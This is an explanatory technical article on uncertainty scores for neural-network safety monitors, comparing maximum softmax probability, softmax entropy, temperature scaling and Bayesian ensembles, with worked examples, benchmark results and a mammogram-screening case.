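# Softmax entropy and Bayesian neural networks as uncertainty measures for safety monitoring

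## What a safety monitor needs from an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is a number attached to one prediction of a neural network, higher when the prediction deserves less trust. A safety monitor computes this score while the network is in use and triggers an action, such as review by a person, when the score crosses a threshold. One kind of score comes from the network's own output. The softmax function turns that output into a probability for each possible answer, and probabilities spread across several answers suggest doubt. A more principled alternative is a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many plausible networks. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it, for instance by training several networks separately and averaging their outputs. Softmax scores require almost no extra work, while the approximations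 need extra training, extra fitting or more computation for each prediction. Whether this extra work produces a better monitor is mostly an empirical question, but the answer depends on what the score is for.

Breast cancer screening illustrates what a safety monitor needs from an uncertainty score. In the Dutch national programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues studied how much of that reading a neural network could take over, and a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), gives their results. They had 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, and they used half the women to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. For each exam, the network produced a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score, which was an entropy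 (a measure of spread) computed from the malignancy score of the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty was low, the system decided whether to recall the woman for further tests; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The network handled 38% of exams alone, and the rates of recall (23.6 against 23.9 per thousand) and cancer detection (6.6 against 6.7) barely changed.

Three exams in the release show what the monitor contributes. Two women had invasive cancers that the network alone would have missed, but their uncertainty scores of 0.86 and 0.98 were high enough to send both exams to radiologists. A third woman, aged 52, had a ductal carcinoma in situ and an uncertainty score of only 0.57, and the hybrid system would have cleared her. Hers was the only screen-detected cancer that the system would have missed in this way. The study was retrospective and used exams from 2003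 to 2018, so the thresholds did not affect anyone's care.

A network need not beat the doctors for this arrangement to pay. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar scheme on German data, with funding from Vara, the company that employed several of them. On exams from two screening sites that had contributed nothing to training, the network alone found 84.6% of the cancers, against 87.2% for a single radiologist, and it was also worse at recognising healthy women (91.3% against 93.4%). Yet when the network decided only the clear-cut exams and the radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity rose 2.6 percentage points above the radiologist's own and specificity rose 1.0. All of that gain depends on the score picking out the right exams. (The dataset held only cancers that screening had caught, so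 the simulation is silent on cancers that both readers overlook.)

### Score, threshold and action

A safety monitor compares the uncertainty score u(x) for an input x with a threshold τ. If u(x) ≤ τ, the system uses the prediction; if u(x) > τ, it takes the fallback action instead. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) states the same rule with a confidence score, which is high when uncertainty is low. The paper doesn't specify how the score is computed, so its formulation covers softmax scores, Bayesian scores and any other score that tends to separate wrong predictions from right ones.

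For a classifier, the raw material is usually the logits. A network that chooses among K classes ends in K numbers, z₁ to z_K, one per class. These can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax, for example, turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These numbers are positive and sum to 1, like probabilities, but they don't necessarily match how often each class is correct, which matters a great deal for a safety monitor.

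Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, treat uncertainty monitors as part of the safety engineering of cars. Engineers first try to remove faults at design time. If too many remain, they add a mechanism that detects faults while the system is running and reacts to them. An uncertainty monitor is one such detector. On this view, the continuous score is only a tool for deciding whether a fault is present or absent. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car may carry a very different risk from mistaking a car for a pedestrian, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. Engineers also have to design a sensible reaction, because detecting a fault does not by itself make a car safer.

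Such a detector can fail by missing incorrect predictions or by flagging correct ones. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues sort predictions by whether they are correct and by whether the score falls on the certain or the uncertain side of the threshold. The dangerous predictions are the certain and incorrect ones, such as a pedestrian classified with high confidence as a static object; the same mistake with low confidence would have triggered a fallback. They call the share of all predictions that are certain and incorrect the remaining error rate. Treating every prediction as uncertain would bring this rate to zero but keep the car in fallback mode permanently, so they also report the remaining accuracy rate, the share of all predictions that are certain and correct.

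### The inputs that cause failures

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish three sources of error, using the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. The first is an ordinary error on an input much like the training data. The picture may lack the evidence needed to identify the animal, or the network may fit that region of the data badly. The second is covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the conditions change. The image may be blurred, come from a different camera, or show a breed of ape that was absent from the training data. "Ape" is still the right answer, but the network may no longer predict it. In medicine, a new scanner or hospital can have the same effect. The third is an image of a class that was absent from the training data, such as a meerkat or a house number. Every prediction is then a failure, because none of the classes the network can choose from is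 correct.

Covariate shift and unseen classes are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those in training. Researchers call the shifted inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). Jaeger and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the classifier's errors rather than OOD inputs as such, and I think their argument is persuasive for any system with a defined task. The monitor should raise an alarm when the network misclassifies an ordinary photograph, but not when it correctly classifies a slightly blurred ape. Research on OOD detection tends to reward methods for flagging outliers, whether or not the classifier fails on them, while research on misclassification has mostly tested only on inputs drawn from the training distribution. A score that performs very well in one of these literatures may therefore never have been tested on the failures that matter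 in the other.

AI safety researchers came to the problem largely through distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists it as a research problem and asks how a system could recognise that it had left the conditions of its training and behave cautiously there. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) makes monitoring one of its main research areas and includes anomaly detection and calibration in it. As in the mammogram case, the practical worry is that people can step in only if they learn in time that there is a reason to.

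### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds, which do not correspond one-to-one to these sources of error. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. If two diseases look identical on an X-ray, and half the patients with that picture have each, even the best possible reader could only give each disease a probability of 50%, and more X-rays of the same kind would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model. If a network was trained only on images from one make of scanner, there is no good reason to trust its output on images from another make, even if a radiologist would find them clear.

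Much of the argument for Bayesian methods rests on the distinction between doubt about a network's weights and other kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary network has a single set of weights, so its softmax output does not separately represent doubt about whether those weights are right. Bayesian methods are meant to capture this doubt by averaging over many plausible sets of weights.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest, because what counts as noise depends on the model one has adopted. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. We treat the outcome as irreducibly random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Similarly, in the X-ray case, a blood test might separate the two diseases. *JUCAL* (2026),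 a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes the general point that more samples of the same kind don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can.

Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this fails on the most obvious reading of "data", which is more of the same training data. In the counterexample, all the training data come from input region A, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region B, every label equals a single hidden bit, and data from A carry no information about it. A million more examples from A leave the uncertainty about B at its maximum, whereas one example from B removes it. In a noisier version, a small fraction η of the training data comes from B, and n examples barely reduce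 the uncertainty about B until n is around 1/η. So if one training image in ten thousand comes from the new scanner, it may take about ten thousand images before the uncertainty about that scanner falls noticeably. An alarm caused by unfamiliar inputs is therefore a reason to collect data from their source, since more of the old data may not reduce the uncertainty.

### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score should rank predictions well and be calibrated, two different properties that people often confuse. Ranking well means giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

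The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For failure detection it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A perfect ordering gives 100%, and a coin flip gives 50%. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin B_m between average confidence and the fraction correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

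$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) gives a toy example of two models that differ in calibration but rank their predictions identically. Both make the same predictions on 10,000 inputs, and each prediction is correct with some probability x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 1 reports x as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model 2 reports 0.9 + 0.1x, so its confidence never drops below 90%. In the simulation, Model 1 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 and Model 2 has an ECE of 0.45. Model 2's confidence exceeds its true accuracy by 0.9(1 − x), which averages 0.45. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions is 0.82 for both models, because their scores put the predictions in the same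 order.

For a monitor with a tuned threshold, only the order of the scores matters. Referring every prediction that scores below 0.5 under Model 1 selects the same predictions as referring every one below 0.95 under Model 2. Jaeger and colleagues describe the general procedure of using a validation set with known answers to pick a cut-off that meets a practical requirement, such as filtering out only 20% of cases or letting through at most 5% errors. This doesn't require interpreting the score as a probability. Verboom's team also found their thresholds empirically, on half the data.

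Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability. Suppose a hospital adopts the rule "refer any case with less than a 90% chance of being right" without tuning the threshold. The rule would refer nine in ten of Model 1's cases and none of Model 2's, although half of Model 2's predictions are wrong. Calibration also matters to a doctor who uses a displayed "95%" to decide how closely to examine a scan, and to a planner who multiplies the probability of an error by its severity.

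Good calibration alone does not make an uncertainty score useful to a monitor. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 50%, the same as chance. A paper that reports only a lower ECE therefore has not shown that its method catches more failures.

### Risk, coverage and AURC

The risk-coverage curve shows how many errors get past the monitor, which AUROC does not measure. Coverage is the fraction of predictions the system accepts at a given threshold, and risk is the error rate among those predictions. Lowering the uncertainty threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks predictions well, also lowers risk.

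A model might make ten predictions and get two wrong. In a ranking from most to least uncertain, the two errors might come first and third.

| Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 1 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 7 or fewer | 0 | 70% or less | 0% |

Referring three cases to a person reduces the system's risk from 20% to zero. Risk rises slightly as coverage falls from 90% to 80%, because the monitor rejects a correct prediction. The AUROC is 15/16, or about 94%, because only one of the sixteen pairs of an error and a correct prediction is in the wrong order.

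The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the table as the risk averaged over all thresholds, where lower is better. A plain average over the ten coverage levels gives 0.044. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.034, so AURC values from different implementations are not always comparable. A score that ordered the predictions at random would have an average risk of 0.2, the classifier's error rate.

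Researchers disagree about which of the two measures to use. Bernhardt and colleagues choose AUROC because AURC mixes the quality of the score with the accuracy of the classifier. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so it can have a lower AURC even if its uncertainty score is no better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues choose AURC because many methods alter the classifier, and AUROC can improve when the classifier gets worse. Suppose a new training method changes only one of the ten predictions above, turning the second most uncertain from right to wrong. The three errors are now the three most uncertain predictions, so AUROC rises from 94% to 100% even though the classifier makes one more error. AURC gets worse, rising from 0.044 to 0.065.

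Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different choices. If the network is fixed and only the score varies, accuracy stays the same and AUROC is a fair way to compare the scores. Comparisons between a softmax score and a Bayesian approximation rarely meet this condition, because averaging over several networks changes the predictions as well as the scores. In those comparisons, AUROC should be reported with accuracy, and AURC is the better single number for someone deploying the whole system. However, even AURC averages over thresholds that no one would use. A hospital that can refer three cases in ten cares mainly about the risk at 70% coverage.

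## Computing maximum softmax probability and softmax entropy

Most softmax monitors use one of two scores, and a few lines of code compute either from the logits. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which some papers call the maximum softmax response, is the probability that the network gives to its chosen class. It is high when the network is confident, so subtracting it from 1 turns it into an uncertainty score:

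$$u_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_{c}\, p_c$$

Softmax entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over all K classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

A class with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally probable. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the previous section, 1 − MSP is 0.33 and the entropy is 0.83 nats. The maximum entropy for three classes is 1.10 nats.

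With two classes, a monitor with a tuned threshold works equally well with MSP or entropy. The two probabilities sum to 1, so entropy falls as MSP rises, and both scores rank any set of predictions in the same order of uncertainty. With three or more classes, MSP does not depend on how the network divides the remaining probability, but entropy does. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have an MSP of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats. The two scores can also rank predictions in opposite orders. MSP ranks (0.55, 0.45, 0) as more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but entropy ranks it as less uncertain (0.69 nats against 0.95).

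Intuition doesn't settle which ranking is right. *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) compares two predictions over ten classes, both with 0.9 on the top class. One puts the remaining 0.1 on a single class, and the other spreads it evenly over nine. The paper suggests that the first deserves more confidence because the network is choosing between only two options, and its entropy is also lower (0.33 nats against 0.54). But one could as easily argue the reverse, because in the second prediction every class except the top one has a probability of only about 0.01.

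### The Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established MSP as the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers, ran them on test data, split the predictions into right and wrong ones, and measured how well MSP alone separated the two groups. Their image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes).

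| Dataset | Test error | Mean MSP of wrong predictions | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The MNIST classifier's average MSP on its wrong predictions was 86%, so MSP was a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction was correct. MSP still ranked predictions well, because it was usually higher for correct predictions.

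A detector with an AUROC of 97% can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of alarms that are real errors, averaged over alarm thresholds that catch anything from a few of the errors to all of them. On MNIST it was 48%, far better than the 1.7% that random alarms would achieve, but a reviewer would still find that many of the flagged digits had been classified correctly.

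The same paper also tested inputs from outside the training distribution. When the MNIST classifier received random Gaussian noise, its mean confidence was 91%, even though the images contained no digits. MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits had probabilities even closer to 1, and that difference is enough for a threshold to work. Letters in various typefaces were harder to separate from digits (AUROC 85%), and the classifier's mean confidence on them was 92%.

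The weakest result came from a part-of-speech tagger, a network that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. MSP distinguished words in tweets from words in newswire with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC for weblog text was only 61%, and mean confidence on the weblog words was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblog prose is closer in style to newswire than tweets are. An AUROC of 61% is close to useless for a monitor meant to detect that the source of the text has changed. It is less of a problem for a monitor meant to catch errors, since the tagger may label many weblog words correctly.

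### Whether entropy or MSP ranks better

Hendrycks and Gimpel say in a footnote that they also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution as a score, and that its results were highly correlated with those for MSP. This divergence equals ln K − H(p), so it ranks predictions by confidence exactly as entropy does. The footnote is therefore an early comparison of entropy with MSP, in which the two gave similar results.

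In later comparisons, entropy detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than MSP. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. The average AUROC was 88.4% with entropy and 87.7% with MSP. The two scores tied when the training set was MNIST, and entropy led by 2.0 points when it was CIFAR-100, which has by far the most classes to share the remaining probability. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then adapted to a new task, the averages were 99.5% with entropy and 99.0% with MSP.

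*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) also finds that entropy outperforms maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 classifiers in every comparison, by 0.15 to 0.54 points. The choice of training loss mattered far more. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, the AUROC of entropy was 88.4% after ordinary training and 94.9% after training with the paper's proposed loss.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, ran a harder test on 484 ImageNet classifiers. (They have since replaced this preprint with two papers.) For each classifier, they sorted thousands of unseen classes by the average confidence it assigned them and built eleven test sets, from level 0, the easiest, to level 10. They repeated the sorting for entropy, because sets chosen to be hard for MSP might have given entropy an unfair advantage. For the median classifier, entropy beat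 MSP at most levels, but not at levels 7, 8 and 9. These exceptions matter because unseen classes that receive high confidence are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

Entropy has no such lead on ordinary errors. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 had an AURC of 0.070 with MSP and 0.077 with entropy. The two scores performed almost equally on the other five unshifted test sets.

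One reason to expect this pattern is that MSP alone determines the chance of error when a network's probabilities are accurate. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) each have a 40% chance of being wrong. Entropy can therefore improve error detection only where the probabilities are inaccurate, which is most likely on unfamiliar inputs. MSP is the natural default for detecting errors on known classes, but a team worried mainly about unseen classes has a weak reason to prefer entropy.

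### Temperature scaling

The MSP of a large network is often too high to be read as the probability of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found an expected calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. They proposed temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

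$$p_c^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}}$$

To fit T, one first trains the network as usual and then leaves its weights alone. Next, one runs it on labelled examples that it did not train on and records the logits. A search then finds the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels y_i:

$$L(T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}^{(T)}(x_i)$$

This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An example adds 4.6 to the total if the network assigned the correct class a probability of 1%, but 1.6 if it assigned 20%. For an overconfident network, raising T reduces the large penalties by more than it increases the small ones, so the best T is above 1. The monitor then uses this T for every new input.

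A temperature above 1 flattens the output distribution. At T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. As T grows, every probability approaches 1/K, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. Temperature doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

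This single number reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Finding it takes about ten iterations, or a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues also tried a full matrix transformation of the logits, but its thousands of parameters overfitted the small validation set and raised the CIFAR-100 error to 25.5%. Temperature scaling assumes that the validation data and the data seen in use come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on images from one hospital's scanner may be wrong for another's.

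### Why temperature can change the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes for a single input, and it is easy to conclude that it never changes the order of the inputs either. The literature is confusing on this. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write that it improves "calibration but not ranking", yet their own analysis explains that it can reorder inputs. The formula for MSP at temperature T shows when this happens. Writing ĉ for the predicted class,

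$$\mathrm{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \hat{c}} e^{-(z_{\hat{c}} - z_k)/T}}$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so the ranking of inputs depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same T preserves that ranking. With more classes, the sum also depends on how many other classes there are. At a low temperature, the class with the second-highest logit dominates the sum, while at a high temperature, classes with much lower logits contribute nearly as much.

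Two predictions over three classes show the reversal:

| Logits | MSP, T = 1 | MSP, T = 5 | Entropy, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9.5, −50) | 0.62 | 0.525 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| (5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.94 | 0.502 | 0.26 | 1.04 |

At T = 1, both scores rate the first prediction as more uncertain because its top two classes are nearly tied. At T = 5, both rate the second as more uncertain because its top class has two competitors with substantial probability, while the first has only one. The MSP ranking reverses at T = 3/ln 2, or about 4.3. Entropy gives more weight to how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, so its ranking reverses at a lower temperature, about 1.8.

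Temperature scaling can also give different MSPs to predictions that started with the same one. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) derives this by showing that temperature scaling amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both start with an MSP of 0.6, but at T = 2 their MSPs are 0.55 and 0.46. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) uses the same property to build sets of labels that should contain the correct one. Its sets were smaller when it built them from temperature-scaled probabilities.

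It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tested three architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left selective performance almost unchanged. Galil and colleagues fitted the temperature T on 5,000 ImageNet images, tested on the other 45,000, and found that AUROC improved for most of their classifiers. However, it tended to get worse for classifiers with a fitted temperature above 1, which is what overconfident networks need to be calibrated. A team can use different temperatures for the displayed probability and the alarm. It can show the doctor a probability computed with the fitted T and trigger the alarm with a score computed at T = 1, if that ranks errors better on held-out data.

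### Rounding to exactly 1

Low numerical precision can do more damage than a badly chosen temperature. Jaeger and colleagues stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and saw the performance of MSP collapse. Returning to the usual 32 bits reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The cause is the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so a probability of 0.99999999 is rounded to exactly 1. This happens once the top logit leads the others by roughly 17 (about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit). Two predictions with leads of 18 and 30 therefore both get an MSP of 1, and the monitor cannot distinguish them, even though the logits imply that the first is about 160,000 times as likely to be wrong as the second.

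This problem was severe on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer, a type of image network that tends to be both accurate and very confident. Every row below uses the same network and predictions, and only the precision of the softmax calculation differs.

| Precision | Predictions with MSP rounded to 1 | Failure-detection AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 0.0076 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 0.0035 |
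| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.00095 |

Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic also limits the operator's choice of threshold. The operator can refer the 18% of images with an MSP below 1, but referring any more means referring every image, because the rest all have an MSP of exactly 1. A hospital with the staff to review 30% of its cases would have to pick the extra 12% at random.

32-bit arithmetic rounded only 1.5% of a smaller convolutional network's predictions on the same dataset, and the network's AUROC did not change. The rounding problem therefore grows with the network's confidence. If a published paper computes MSP for a vision transformer in 32-bit arithmetic and reports that a more elaborate score beats it, part of the difference may come from rounding.

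Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Converting the probabilities afterwards doesn't help, because the differences between them are already lost. The 64-bit conversion is preferable because temperature scaling can also change how the inputs rank. Pearce and colleagues encountered the same saturation and divided the logits by 10 before computing entropy. This raised the average AUROC of their pre-trained networks from 99.5% to 99.7%, though changes in ranking may account for some of that gain.

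Another way out is to avoid numbers close to 1 altogether and rank predictions by the log-odds of an error:

$$\ell(x) = \ln \sum_{k \neq \hat{c}} e^{z_k - z_{\hat{c}}}$$

MSP equals 1/(1 + e^ℓ), so this score ranks predictions in the same order as 1 − MSP. With a single rival, leads of 18 and 30 become scores of −18 and −30, which 32-bit arithmetic can distinguish. Entropy is also less affected by the fault than MSP, because it uses the small probabilities directly, and 32-bit numbers can represent values far below 10⁻³⁰. Entropy loses this advantage if the code replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, as some implementations do to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

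### A procedure for computing the score

1. Take the logits from the network before any softmax, and convert them to 64-bit numbers.
2. Start with T = 1. If a person or another program will read the MSP as a probability, also fit T on held-out labelled data.
3. Divide the logits by T, subtract the largest from all of them (this prevents overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged), and apply the softmax.
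4. Compute both 1 − MSP and entropy, since the second costs almost nothing once the first is available.
5. Count the predictions with an MSP of exactly 1. If there are more than a handful, replace 1 − MSP with the log-odds score.
6. On a second held-out set, with failures like those expected in use, compare the AUROC of the scores at T = 1 and at the fitted T. Keep the best combination, and only then choose a threshold.

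## Why a softmax network can be confident and wrong

Even a correctly computed softmax score can mislead a monitor, because it depends entirely on the logits. A digit classifier may give a probability of 99.9% to "7" when its input is a photograph of a shoe, which makes both 1 − MSP and softmax entropy close to zero. This can happen because the network is extrapolating far beyond its training data, or because it maps the shoe to the same internal features as a digit. The network may also produce the same output for an ambiguous input as for an unfamiliar one, and the softmax function discards some of the information in the logits. Researchers disagree about how much each of these problems matters in practice, and the most detailed measurements come from a paper that defends softmax confidence.

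### Extrapolation far from the training data

Many networks consist of layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of these networks gets close to 100% on nearly any input if one multiplies it by a large enough number.

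1. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to one formula for the logits, z = Vx + b. The patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own V and b. Every region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
2. Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because convexity would put the stretch in between inside the region as well. With finitely many regions to visit, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
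3. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. The class with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead of the others, so its probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, since the scores of two such classes could rise together indefinitely. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

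Suppose the two logits of a two-class network differ by 0.5a at distance a along a ray. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5a)), which approaches 1 exponentially fast as a grows.

| Distance a | Logit gap | Confidence | Softmax entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |

If all the training data lie near a = 1, the network has learned nothing about inputs at a = 20. Yet its entropy there is more than a thousand times lower, so a monitor would trust the most distant input the most. Temperature scaling only postpones the problem. At T = 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at a = 20 instead of at a = 10. (The next section works through the same ray for a Bayesian network.)

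Overconfidence far from the data also depends on the layers below the softmax. Hein and colleagues also prove that a network built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs near the training points, gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K far from the data, even though it uses the same softmax. In a ReLU network, the outputs of the layers below the softmax continue in a straight line indefinitely as the input moves away from the data.

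Hein and colleagues also measured the smallest scaling factor that raised a trained network's confidence on images of random noise to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Real images can't be scaled that far because pixels have a maximum brightness, and the researchers acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. But when they scaled up noise images and then cut the pixels back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset. Limiting pixel values therefore protects against overconfidence less than one might expect, at least for noise.

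Many other kinds of data have no such bound. For example, a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove that MSP and entropy each approach a constant as one feature grows and the rest stay fixed. The result extends to scores computed from several ReLU networks, including ensembles of separately trained networks and variational methods, which sample networks from an approximate distribution over the weights. In each case, the scores level off because once a network's logits are far enough apart, increasing the feature further hardly changes its softmax output or the average of several such outputs.

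The constant value is not always low. Suppose five networks are all certain about a distant input, but three choose class A and two choose class B. Their averaged prediction is 60% to 40%, with an entropy of 0.67 nats, which would probably trigger an alarm. If all five choose A, the entropy is zero. In either case, moving the input ten times further away does not change the entropy. An ensemble can therefore flag a distant input if its members disagree about it, but distance does not guarantee that they will.

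Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this on two interlocking crescents of points. Both a standard ensemble and MC dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off, had large open areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were much smaller for an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. The theorem assumes that every feature affects every logit in the last region, so it does not apply when, for instance, a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result holds for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

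Both theorems show that, in the limit, a score stops responding to distance or responds the wrong way. They don't predict how the score behaves on inputs that may be only moderately far from the training data, such as a scan from a new hospital or a photograph of an unseen animal.

### Mixing ambiguity with ignorance

A softmax network can give the same output for two different reasons. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should get about 50% for each. A picture of a shirt might get the same two probabilities because the network has never learned anything about shirts. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so a monitor cannot use it to distinguish an ambiguous digit from an unfamiliar input.

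Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that standard benchmarks hide this problem because almost every image in MNIST or CIFAR-10 has one clear label. They created Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with generated ones that have several plausible labels, and used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as the unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high and overlapped with those for both groups of digits. Softmax had an AUROC of 84.0% for telling clothing from digits, against 97.7% for an ensemble. Pearce and colleagues measured about 94% for softmax after training on ordinary MNIST, so the ambiguous digits probably account for much of the difference, although the two groups did not use identical set-ups.

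Mukhoti and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, which two networks can illustrate. On the ambiguous digit, both networks give 50% to "1" and 50% to "7". On the shirt, one network gives 100% to "1" and the other gives 100% to "7". The averaged prediction is 50% to 50% for both inputs, but each network's entropy is 0.69 nats on the digit and zero on the shirt. Anyone who deployed just one of the networks would trust its answer about the shirt far more than its answer about the digit.

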